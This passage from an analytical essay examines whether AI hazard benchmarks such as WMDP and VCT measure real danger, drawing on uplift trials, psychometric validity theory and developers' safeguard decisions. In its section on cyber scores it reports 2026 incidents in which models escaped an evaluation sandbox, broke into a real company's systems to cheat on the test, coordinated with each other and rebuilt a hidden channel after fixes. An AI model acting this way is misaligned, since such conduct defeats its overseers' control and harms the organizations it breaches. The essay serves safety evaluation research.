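Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't show that a safety benchmark is badly made, because "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together. Benchmark makers also often describe their target so loosely that nobody can tell whether a benchmark measures it badly or defines it differently. The analysis of individual answers assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, which may be false, and the comparisons between concepts don't remove the effect of general ability. The results seem to hold across generations of models. When Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both halves, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models. The ninth result kept its direction but was too uncertain to confirm with half the models.

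### WMDP's place in the comparison

WMDP is the only hazard evaluation among the 56. Desai and colleagues labeled it "Unsafe Behavior" and grouped it with a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a test for tendencies linked to risks from advanced AI. Unlike those two, which test how a model tends to behave, WMDP tests what it knows. A model could know a lot of virology without being sycophantic, so the agreement within this group is very little evidence of whether WMDP measures hazardous knowledge well.

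The scoring also changed what WMDP measured. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so it could score at most 33.4 percent. That is about half of what a small open model scored on the biology section in 2024. Counting refusals as wrong makes sense in a test of unsafe behavior, since a model that refuses has behaved safely. In a test of knowledge it is a serious error, much larger than any that the few refusals in Meta's WMDP tests could have caused.

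Refusals alone can create a format effect in a matrix. A model that refuses both biology and cyber questions will rank low on both, so the two sets will seem to agree for a reason unrelated to either subject.

Desai and colleagues considered only single-turn benchmarks, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one response, to limit the amount of computing needed. This excluded Cybench, "The Last Ones" and every other agent test. The study shows that format can outweigh subject in AI benchmarks generally, but it can't show whether this is true of hazard tests because it included only one, in one format.

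### WMDP and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is an older study but more informative about WMDP itself. It examines which safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Several of WMDP's makers co-wrote the study.

They gave 26 chat models 12 general tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, as a single capability score for each model. It captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then correlated scores on each section of WMDP with this capability score and, for 21 of the models, with the estimated computing power used in training.

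| WMDP section | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they reversed WMDP's scores so that a higher number meant a safer model. The table uses the original accuracy scores, which rise with capability.

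These correlations are very high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure similar things. The 12 general tests are a fairer comparison. If one component captures 71 percent of their variation, a typical test in the set correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. The correlations for WMDP's three sections fall on either side of that figure, so WMDP behaved much like another test of general capability.

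Some of this correlation comes from the wide range of models tested, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. Almost any test of knowledge would separate the top of that range from the bottom. The correlation could be a good deal lower among the leading models of 2026, which are much closer in ability. All three WMDP sections are also multiple-choice, so the data can't separate a general ability from skill at answering that type of question.

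Ren and colleagues conclude that models become more dangerous as they become more capable. This is plausible, because a model that learns more biology will usually learn more of the biology an attacker could use. If so, scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, should rise with capability, and a test of such knowledge whose scores didn't rise would be suspect.

Alternatively, WMDP may add little to a general capability score. Ren and colleagues take this view of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. They call both redundant, with correlations with capability of 0.777 and 0.888. They treat WMDP differently because their concern is safetywashing, and a developer can't present a rising score on a test of weapons knowledge as good news about safety. That distinction is fair for their purpose, but it doesn't show that WMDP measures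 anything beyond general capability.

Both explanations could be true. Danger might grow with capability while WMDP added nothing to a general score, in which case developers could use the general score and save themselves the trouble. To find out, evaluators need a measure of danger that doesn't come from another question set, such as how much each model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task. They could then calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely WMDP tracks that help among models with the same general score:

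$$r_{WH \cdot G} = \frac{r_{WH} - r_{WG}\,r_{HG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{WG}^2)(1-r_{HG}^2)}}$$

Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.875 between WMDP biology scores and general capability. Suppose that capability correlates with the help a model gives at 0.80. If WMDP correlates with help at 0.75, the partial correlation between the two, controlling for capability, is only 0.17, so WMDP adds little to the general score. If WMDP correlates with help at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.69, and WMDP measures something important that the general score does not. In both cases danger grows with capability, and WMDP would look like a good test to someone who checked only its correlation with help.

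An experiment would give stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers could give some novices a model and others the same model with its hazardous knowledge removed. If the altered model kept its general abilities but helped novices less, the knowledge that WMDP measures would matter separately from general capability. If it helped just as much, general capability would be the better explanation. The removal might damage harmless knowledge that the task requires, so the researchers would have to test for that.

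Model size also complicates these comparisons. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often stand in for size. Ren and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since training compute, which tends to rise with size, predicts WMDP scores about as well as their capability score does. Kearns proposes a three-level statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an approach based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size to its performance.

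The same approach could show whether models of similar size differ on WMDP in the same way they differ on other hazard tests. It would be hard to apply to the models that matter most, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading systems.

### Testing without a trusted yardstick

Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks, rather than each benchmark with a standard, because they found that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated well enough to judge others against. Hazard tests have the same problem, so an evaluator who checks WMDP against another biology benchmark is comparing two tests of doubtful validity.

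As with COMPAS, agreement between two tests that share a flaw gives what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security." The formula for a test score shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two biology tests both produce scores of the form

$$x = \theta + b + \epsilon$$

where *θ* is the ability to help an attacker, *b* is skill at exams, and *ε* is noise that differs between the tests. Let *θ* vary across models with a variance of 1, *b* with a variance of 3 and *ε* with a variance of 1, all independently. The two tests will correlate with each other at 4/5, or 0.8, which most people would call good agreement. But each will correlate with the ability to help an attacker at only 1/√5, or about 0.45. Adding a third test with the same flaw would make the evidence look stronger without improving it.

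Jacobs and Wallach also describe a dilemma for anyone who builds a new test. If its results differ from those of the established measure, people distrust it, but if they match exactly, the new test is probably unnecessary. They conclude that a new measure should deviate only slightly from existing ones, for reasons its makers can defend. That advice works when the established measure is good. But people build cyber ranges, which cost far more than question sets such as WMDP, because they think question sets miss something. A cyber range ought therefore to disagree with WMDP on some models. Its makers can make the disagreement informative by predicting beforehand which models' results will differ and why.

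In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends an approach that centers on predictions of this kind. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a written theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers check whether the whole pattern of results fits the theory, so no single test has to serve as the standard.

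Freiesleben contrasts this with two later accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom, a psychologist, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, since researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviors to mechanisms inside them. Messick and the measurement theorist Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben finds this approach more practical, but says it gives too little guidance on what a complex ability such as reasoning is.

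He proposes that researchers describe the network before building any tests, design and check tests of narrow tasks, combine them into scores for broader capabilities, and compare the correlations with those the theory predicts. His example is reasoning, not hazards, but a network for novice biological uplift might include these predictions:

- Removing hazardous biology from a model lowers its scores on every biology hazard test and leaves its hacking scores alone.
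- Giving models web search narrows the gaps between them on WMDP, which mostly tests facts, more than on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was designed to resist searching.
- Models keep roughly the same order when evaluators rewrite multiple-choice questions as open ones.
- Among models with equal general scores, those that do better on the virology test give novices more help when an experiment fails.

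Any of these could turn out to be false, which makes them more useful than another correlation between two question sets.

A network also changes how an evaluator should interpret WMDP's correlation with general capability. The leading theory of human mental abilities includes a general factor, so psychologists expect reasoning and memory scores to correlate and don't treat the correlation as a fault in either test. If AI models have something similar, biology and cyber scores should correlate to some extent. The evaluator has to predict how strongly before seeing the data, because afterwards almost any figure can seem reasonable.

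Freiesleben defines a capability score as a weighted average of task scores. This part of his scheme works badly for hazard tests, because an average is misleading when an attacker has to complete every step. A network for hazards would have to represent the order of the steps and which of them are alternatives.

When the results contradict the network, either the tests or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have only begun to validate them. In Meta's case, that would mean checking whether gpt-oss-120b's refusals and the answer-format faults had distorted the ranking before concluding that hacking knowledge and hacking skill diverge. This is a sensible starting point, but it gives a developer a respectable reason to dismiss an alarming score. Evaluators could guard against that by applying the same checks to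 reassuring scores.

Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that an ability causes the scores. Freiesleben accepts this, but replies that if the ability did cause the scores, a coherent pattern of correlations would follow, so failing to find one counts against the theory. A network is therefore more useful for finding bad tests than for confirming good ones. If every measure in it were a written exam, skill at exams could produce the whole pattern. So at least some of the predictions have to be about what people manage to do with a model's help.

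## Comparing scores with laboratory trials and real attacks

Obermeyer and colleagues had records of how ill patients were, so they could show that a hospital risk score was biased. Hazard evaluators have no comparable records. Testing predictive validity requires facts that were not used to compute the scores, and for a weapons test the obvious one is whether anyone used the model to make a weapon.

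Such events are very rare. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster gave a 0.3 percent chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, counting accidents as well as attacks. At that rate, one would happen about every 330 years, so nobody could tell from counting outbreaks whether a new model had doubled the risk.

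Attackers also hide what they do, and a company that notices an attempt has to stop it, so the attempt doesn't show whether the attacker would have succeeded. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several people who may have been trying to use pathogens as weapons, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarizing the *New York Times*.

If developers put the strongest safeguards on the models with the highest scores, those models may cause no more harm than weaker ones, and scores will seem unrelated to harm even if the test is good. Evaluators therefore have to find other outcomes to compare with the scores. In biology they can run trials with harmless tasks, and in cybersecurity they can study past attacks.

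### From question scores to the laboratory

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers fixing failed experiments, while expert virologists scored 22.1 percent. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialties. These results are for the model working alone, so they don't show whether a novice could get the same answers from it or use them.

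In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied whether novices could get the answers. They gave 57 people questions and programming tasks from eight biology test sets, including VCT and ABC-Bench. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using only the internet and using both the internet and AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single programming task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

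Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, which is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

where *p*₁ is the chance of a correct answer with AI and *p*₀ the chance without it. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly 3.5 times. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of the two probabilities, so 4.16 exaggerates the gain for anyone who reads it as "four times as many correct answers." The gain is still large, and it resembles an earlier result. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

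On VCT itself, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, which is above the expert average. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. The novices with AI also scored much lower than o3 had alone, so they did not make full use of the models.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The main outcome was whether they completed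 three tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The last two odds ratios in the table are calculated from the success rates.

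| Result | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, experts compared with o3 alone | 22.1% | 43.8% | Not a measure of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues, eight test sets | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the main three. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with no help or slight harm. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

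### How much the trial rules out

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports "some confidence there was not a large effect." That seems right for the models of mid-2025. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing all three tasks by 4.16, as in the computer-based study, the success rate would have been 3.4 times as high, rising from 6.6 to about 23 percent. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for this outcome is 2.62 times, so chance in a small sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies.

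The trial could have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, they estimate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The observed *U*, the difference between the two success rates, is −1.4 percentage points, but the figures are compatible with values from about −10 to +7. A developer that had set its threshold at five percentage points, the example used in the worked definition of novice uplift, couldn't cite this trial as proof that its model was below the threshold.

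Experts expected a bigger effect than the trial found. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The median virologist predicted 30 and 40 percent, and the median superforecaster 8 and 16 percent. These forecasts are the closest thing to an advance prediction from benchmark scores, and most of them were wrong. But the forecasters used their own judgment about what high scores meant, and the VCT paper never claimed that a score of 43.8 percent implied any particular success rate in a laboratory. The errors are therefore better evidence against the forecasters' interpretation of the scores than against the test itself.

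### Why the results might differ

One explanation is that the hard part of laboratory work is physical, and text can't teach it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation. The results for individual tasks fit it less well. Growing cells takes careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half the people without AI managed it, and AI helped most clearly on that task. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, a largely mental task in which people had to work out which fragments and reagents to use. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong ones.

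A later analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), supports this second explanation. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same kind of problem. A new trial with these models could turn out quite differently if bad advice held participants back, but better advice would change little if the obstacle was physical skill.

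The novices may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but people who are stuck may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from the models. During the trial, people with only the internet increasingly believed that AI would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it helped less than they had at first.

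Zhang and colleagues' study also includes an exception, a long virology task on which novices scored 53.4 percent with AI and 58.2 percent without it. Chance could explain the difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it. If finding the right source accounts for much of the gain elsewhere, people who already have the source will gain less from using AI. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of this task's instructions, so the result can't establish whether that explanation is correct.

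Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. The studies measured different kinds of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues measured success with benchmark questions and computer tasks, so their study is good evidence that novices can extract answers, but it can't show that VCT or any other question set predicts what happens in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial measured a more useful outcome, but that outcome is also a proxy, because the participants did separate, simplified tasks with a harmless virus and were given the materials.

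The trial is also limited as a check on benchmarks because it gives only one uplift estimate for a changing collection of models. Everyone in the AI group could use any of the models, and the companies released new ones during the trial. A benchmark has predictive validity if models with higher scores give more help, and a single estimate can't show whether they do.

### Whether cyber scores foretold real attacks

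In cybersecurity, researchers can examine real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The model did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

In the 2026 incidents, nobody had told the models to attack a real company. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, an extreme case of seeking the scorer. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), reported three incidents in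 which models had reached real organizations' systems while attempting hacking challenges run by another company.

These events are good evidence that some of the ability measured in tests carries over to real systems. The models at Hugging Face found weaknesses, gained wider access and moved between machines, all on systems that no evaluator had designed to be solvable. "The Last Ones" tests much the same skills. AISI had reported in April that a model could finish its simulated attack, and three months later models had gained access to a real company's systems. The lack of defenders in the range was not a good enough reason to dismiss AISI's result.

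But nobody knows how much an extra ten points on a test, or an extra completed run, adds to the chance of an attack. The number of incidents that become public depends on at least four things:

$$N = n \times a \times s \times d$$

Here *n* is the number of times someone runs the model, *a* is the share of runs in which it tries to enter a real system, *s* is its success rate when it tries, and *d* is the share of successes that someone detects and reports. A capability test gives information mainly about *s*.

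Suppose two models each run 1,000 times and the public learns of half of all break-ins. The first model tries to enter a real system in 10 percent of its runs and succeeds in 20 percent of those attempts, so ten break-ins become public. The second tries in only 1 percent of its runs but succeeds in 60 percent of those attempts, so three become public. Someone who compared the models' scores with these incident counts would conclude that the more capable model was safer.

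The 2026 incidents show how much *a* can vary for reasons unrelated to ability. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access. The same models in a properly closed environment would have had the same scores and caused no incident. At OpenAI, the models' behavior during training was a more specific warning than any capability score. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, they had been coordinating to cheat weeks before the attack. After OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, the agents recreated their communication channel within days.

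Even counting the events is difficult. METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Because the agents were exchanging messages, their actions were not independent, and a statistician would have to count them as closer to one break-in than to 700. Siddik classes the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts as preliminary and notes that neither gives a rate at which such incidents recur.

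In the espionage campaign, people were helping the model, and a test of the model alone may underestimate what such a team can do. Scores also depend on how much information the evaluator supplies. Siddik cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of serious known flaws when it had a description of each, and 7 percent when it didn't. Either figure could better predict real attacks, depending on what the attacker already knows.

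There is also no comparison group. The public knows that some capable models broke into real systems, but not how often equally capable models had the chance and didn't, or how weaker models would have behaved in the same environments. No evaluator appears to have published a forecast beforehand of which scores would lead to what kind of incident. The incidents give the tests some support, since both point to growing hacking ability, but they would give the same support to almost any hacking test with rising scores.

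### The data a predictive check would need

A real check would begin with scores that evaluators record before the outcome is known, for several models that differ in ability. They would also publish a prediction, such as how much more often novices will succeed with a model that scores 60 percent on VCT than with one that scores 40. The rest of the data differs between the two fields:

| What to record | Biology | Cybersecurity |
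|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Everyone who starts, including those who give up | Every run or attack, including failures |
| Outcome | Each completed step, and the whole sequence | How far the attacker got, and the damage done |
| Conditions | Training, time, equipment and the baseline tools | Tools, computing budget, human help and the target's defenses |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and what they refused | Which were on, and what they blocked |
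| Quality of help | Whether the advice was right, and whether people followed it | Which steps the model did and which a person did |

For biology, this means giving each model its own group of novices, plus one group with no AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 11.6 percent in the share of novices who finish, a trial would need a little over 500 people in each group, more than six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Counting completed steps instead would require fewer people, but researchers would need evidence that someone who gets further is more likely to finish.

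METR puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and says that good staff are harder to find than money. Its account, written by one of the people who ran the trial, proposes a new trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. These trials would produce the missing series of paired benchmark scores and trial outcomes, but only for novices doing established procedures. METR expects trials of expert teams working on novel designs to be substantially harder to run.

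Even an accurate prediction of a laboratory result wouldn't give the probability of an attack, so people currently estimate that probability by judgment. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so they thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. Stating the assumption this way is useful, but no one has outbreak data to test it.

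Cyber evaluators can get closer to the real outcome. Companies already pay people to attack their networks and report weaknesses. Some could let evaluators do the same with AI models, under supervision and with the usual defenders at work. Because evaluators would know about every attempt, they could estimate the success rate *s* directly, for strong and weak models against the same targets.

Estimating the other quantities requires records that only developers and victims hold. CSIS recommends that government agencies require incident reports and audit logs from the developers whose systems they buy. To support these estimates, the reports would have to include failed and blocked attempts and the total number of runs, and every company would have to define an incident the same way. Reports of near misses would also help, since near misses are more common than successful attacks.

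With such data, an evaluator could use some models to estimate how scores relate to break-ins and test that estimate on others, allowing for differences in defenses and human help. The evaluator should also check whether the hazard score predicts break-ins better than a general capability score does.

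## Judging the consequences of using the scores

Companies act on hazard scores long before anyone can know whether the scores predict attacks. A high score may lead a developer to add safeguards, limit who can use a model, or retrain it until the score falls. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological testing, have argued for decades about whether such effects are part of a test's validity. If they are, an evaluator has to defend not only the claim that a model is dangerous but also what people do about it.

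### Messick's argument

The modern dispute goes back to Samuel Messick, who worked for a large American testing company. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued roughly as follows:

1. Validity is a property of what people conclude from a score and do because of it. It isn't a property of the test itself. The same quiz could be a sound measure of knowledge and an unsound basis for releasing a model.
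2. People use tests to get something done. To judge how well a test does its job, they have to look at what happens when someone uses it, including the side effects.
3. The meaning of a score includes values and expectations about what to do. If the expected effects don't follow, or unexpected ones do, researchers learn something about what the score means.
4. The consequences of using a test are therefore part of the evidence for its construct validity.

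Messick held that harm counts against a test's validity only if it happens because the test leaves out something relevant or includes something irrelevant. He considered harm that follows from an accurate score a problem of social policy. He also rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, because he thought people had to interpret the consequences along with the other evidence.

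Jacobs and Wallach keep the label and go further by asking how using the measurements shapes the world, and what world we want to live in. They conclude that nobody should use a measurement in a setting where doing so would compromise values that people want to uphold. This rule can exclude accurate measurements. For example, a correct measurement of standing height could lead a designer to put a kitchen countertop out of a wheelchair user's reach.

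### The case for a separate question

The education researcher James Popham stated the main objection in the title of a 1997 article, which called consequential validity the "right concern" but the "wrong concept." He wanted people to study the effects of tests without treating those effects as part of validity.

Cizek develops the objection in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. He separates what scores mean from whether people should use them for a given purpose, and argues that each question needs its own evidence. Suppose a state makes students pass a biology exam to graduate, and more of them then stay in school. That supports the policy, but it doesn't show that the exam matches the biology curriculum. A close match also wouldn't show that the state should deny diplomas to students who fail. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgment of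 meaning and use that Messick called for.

Another version of the objection comes from the causal account of validity in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). If a test is valid because the attribute causes the scores, how people use the scores can't change its validity. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, defend keeping politics and science separate. Borsboom (2017) also doubts that people can discover bad social consequences the way physicists discover particles, or that testing agencies will generally end up on the right side of history. The same doubt applies to an AI company that judges the consequences of its own tests.

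Cizek accepts that consequences occasionally reveal a fault in a test. In one experiment, people packed golf balls into cartons while standing very close to an assembly line. Men failed more often because their longer arms were cramped, so the task measured arm length as well as packing speed. Similarly, if criminals kept succeeding with models that had low cyber scores, evaluators should suspect that their test missed something.

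Shepard (2016) argues against the separation view on the grounds that people design tests for a purpose, so researchers should check validity for that purpose. She points to Michael Kane's method in response to the complaint that this makes validity unmanageably broad. In his method, researchers write out the argument for a particular use of the scores and check its most critical claims first. Her argument fits hazard evaluations well because evaluators run them to inform release decisions. Freiesleben prefers to work out what a capability is through networks of predictions, but also expects researchers to need Messick and Kane's approach when they consider the legal and ethical implications of scores.

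Some of the dispute is about what "validity" means. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* points out that the word can refer to the factual claim that a test measures what it is supposed to, or to the evaluative claim that an interpretation of its scores is justified. Messick himself had made a similar distinction in an earlier paper, *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, where he treated the interpretation of a test as a scientific question and its use as an ethical one.

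### Two cases that separate the views

The table applies each view to two invented cases. In the first, an evaluator accurately reports that one freely downloadable model is much better at hacking than the others, and criminals use the report to choose a model. In the second, a set of biology questions overstates a model's knowledge because the answer options give away the answers. The developer adds a filter in response, and it later stops a real attacker.

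| View | Accurate score, harmful result | Poor score, good result |
|---|---|---|
| Messick | The score is valid, and the harm is a problem of social policy. | The score isn't valid, because any use of it requires evidence of what it means. |
| Jacobs and Wallach | The score fails on consequential validity, and the evaluator shouldn't use it this way. | The score does well on consequential validity and badly on content validity. |
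| Cizek and Borsboom | The score is valid, and publishing it is a separate decision. | The score isn't valid, though the filter may be justified on other grounds. |

Messick and his critics reach nearly the same verdicts, so their long disagreement matters less in practice than one might expect. Jacobs and Wallach differ more, and their approach is better in the first case because it requires the evaluator to think about the criminals before publishing, which might be nobody's job under a stricter division of labor.

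The separation view is better in the second case. The filter's success is no evidence that the questions measure dangerous knowledge, but a developer who saw the filter succeed might start to trust the question set and release the next low-scoring model without a filter.

An evaluator can get most of both benefits by reporting two judgments, one on what the score means and one on whether the evidence supports a particular use of it. For the second, Messick recommends comparing the proposed use with its alternatives from several points of view, because each option tends to favor different values.

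### Acting on doubt about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These made the model harder to steal and were meant to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't concluded that the model was capable enough to require them. In the announcement that Ho and Berg quote, it called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible."

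Cizek writes that it would be professionally reckless to use scores whose meaning is unsupported or unclear. The meaning of Anthropic's biology scores was unclear, yet Ho and Berg largely supported its decision to release Opus 4 with safeguards. The decision is defensible because Anthropic concluded only that it couldn't rule out danger. Rising scores and tests that left room for doubt were enough for that conclusion, but concluding that the model was dangerous would have required good tests. The same weak tests would have been a poor reason to release the model without the safeguards.

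A rule of this kind also changes what a developer gains from testing. Ho and Berg note that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, since signs of danger lead to extra safety work. A company that has to add safeguards only after its tests show danger can avoid that work by testing carelessly. If it instead has to add them whenever it can't rule danger out, careless testing leaves it with safeguards that better tests might have shown to be unnecessary.

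However, each company decides for itself when the doubt is large enough. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial on acquiring a bioweapon. Two similar models could end up with different safeguards because their developers ran different tests. Ho and Berg would put more trust in outside evaluators, such as AISI and SecureBio, but point out that these groups may not get the newest models before release.

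Anthropic has continued to take precautions with models below its thresholds. In June 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model fell short of CB-2, the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company still added protections against that risk. This is evidence that its precaution was not just rhetoric for one release, but since the model was below the threshold, the decision rested on the company's judgment.

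### Restricting GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first model at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

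Even if the designation accurately describes what Astra can do, restricting who may use it could do harm, because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and fix it. A hospital outside the chosen group can't use Astra's full abilities to check its own network, and a criminal might find the same weakness with another model. But giving everyone Astra's full abilities could easily do more harm than the restriction.

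Messick's advice to compare alternatives is useful here because OpenAI could give the full version to a few testers, to a wider group of defenders or to nobody. Choosing among these requires evidence that a capability test doesn't provide, such as how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find and how soon attackers will have an equally capable model.

### Training a model to score badly

Developers can also respond to a high score by changing the model. When researchers use WMDP, as its makers intended, to check whether a model has unlearned hazardous material, the score becomes a target. The same happened with test scores in American schools, where teachers began teaching to the test. Jacobs and Wallach describe how districts used such scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, and how schools then manipulated the scores. Developers of safe models want low scores rather than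 high ones, but their scores can also change more than the thing they measure.

Test scores can be misleadingly low when something unrelated to the ability being tested makes the test harder, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. For example, difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge can lower the scores of poor readers who know the subject. Unlearning could similarly teach a model to do badly on multiple-choice questions about pathogens while leaving it able to explain the same facts in a conversation.

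An evaluator can look for this by testing the model before and after unlearning on fresh, open-ended questions about the same facts. Suppose the share of WMDP questions the model can answer, after a correction for guessing, falls from 70 to 5 percent, while its accuracy on the fresh questions falls from 70 to 45 percent. If the fresh questions are a fair measure, 25 points of the 65-point WMDP drop reflect lost knowledge, and the other 40 come from the training's effect on WMDP-style questions.

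The biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld from the public are only a partial check of this type, because they have the same writers and format as the published ones. Other researchers have since recovered some correct answers from unlearned models by training them further. A low score on an open model therefore applies to the version its developer released, which an attacker may be able to change.

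A developer also has more control over its score than a teacher does. Teachers don't usually write the state exam, whereas a company may train the model, choose the test and report the result. Someone outside the training team could keep a second test, in a different format, that the team never sees.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that measurements can change how people understand the thing measured. If researchers keep reporting low WMDP scores as proof that hazardous knowledge is gone, people may come to define hazardous knowledge as whatever WMDP covers. That would be a particularly bad definition because WMDP's makers deliberately left out the most sensitive material.

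### How safety engineers set limits

A company can't know how much doubt justifies a safeguard until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over this decision, along with much of the vocabulary of safety engineering.

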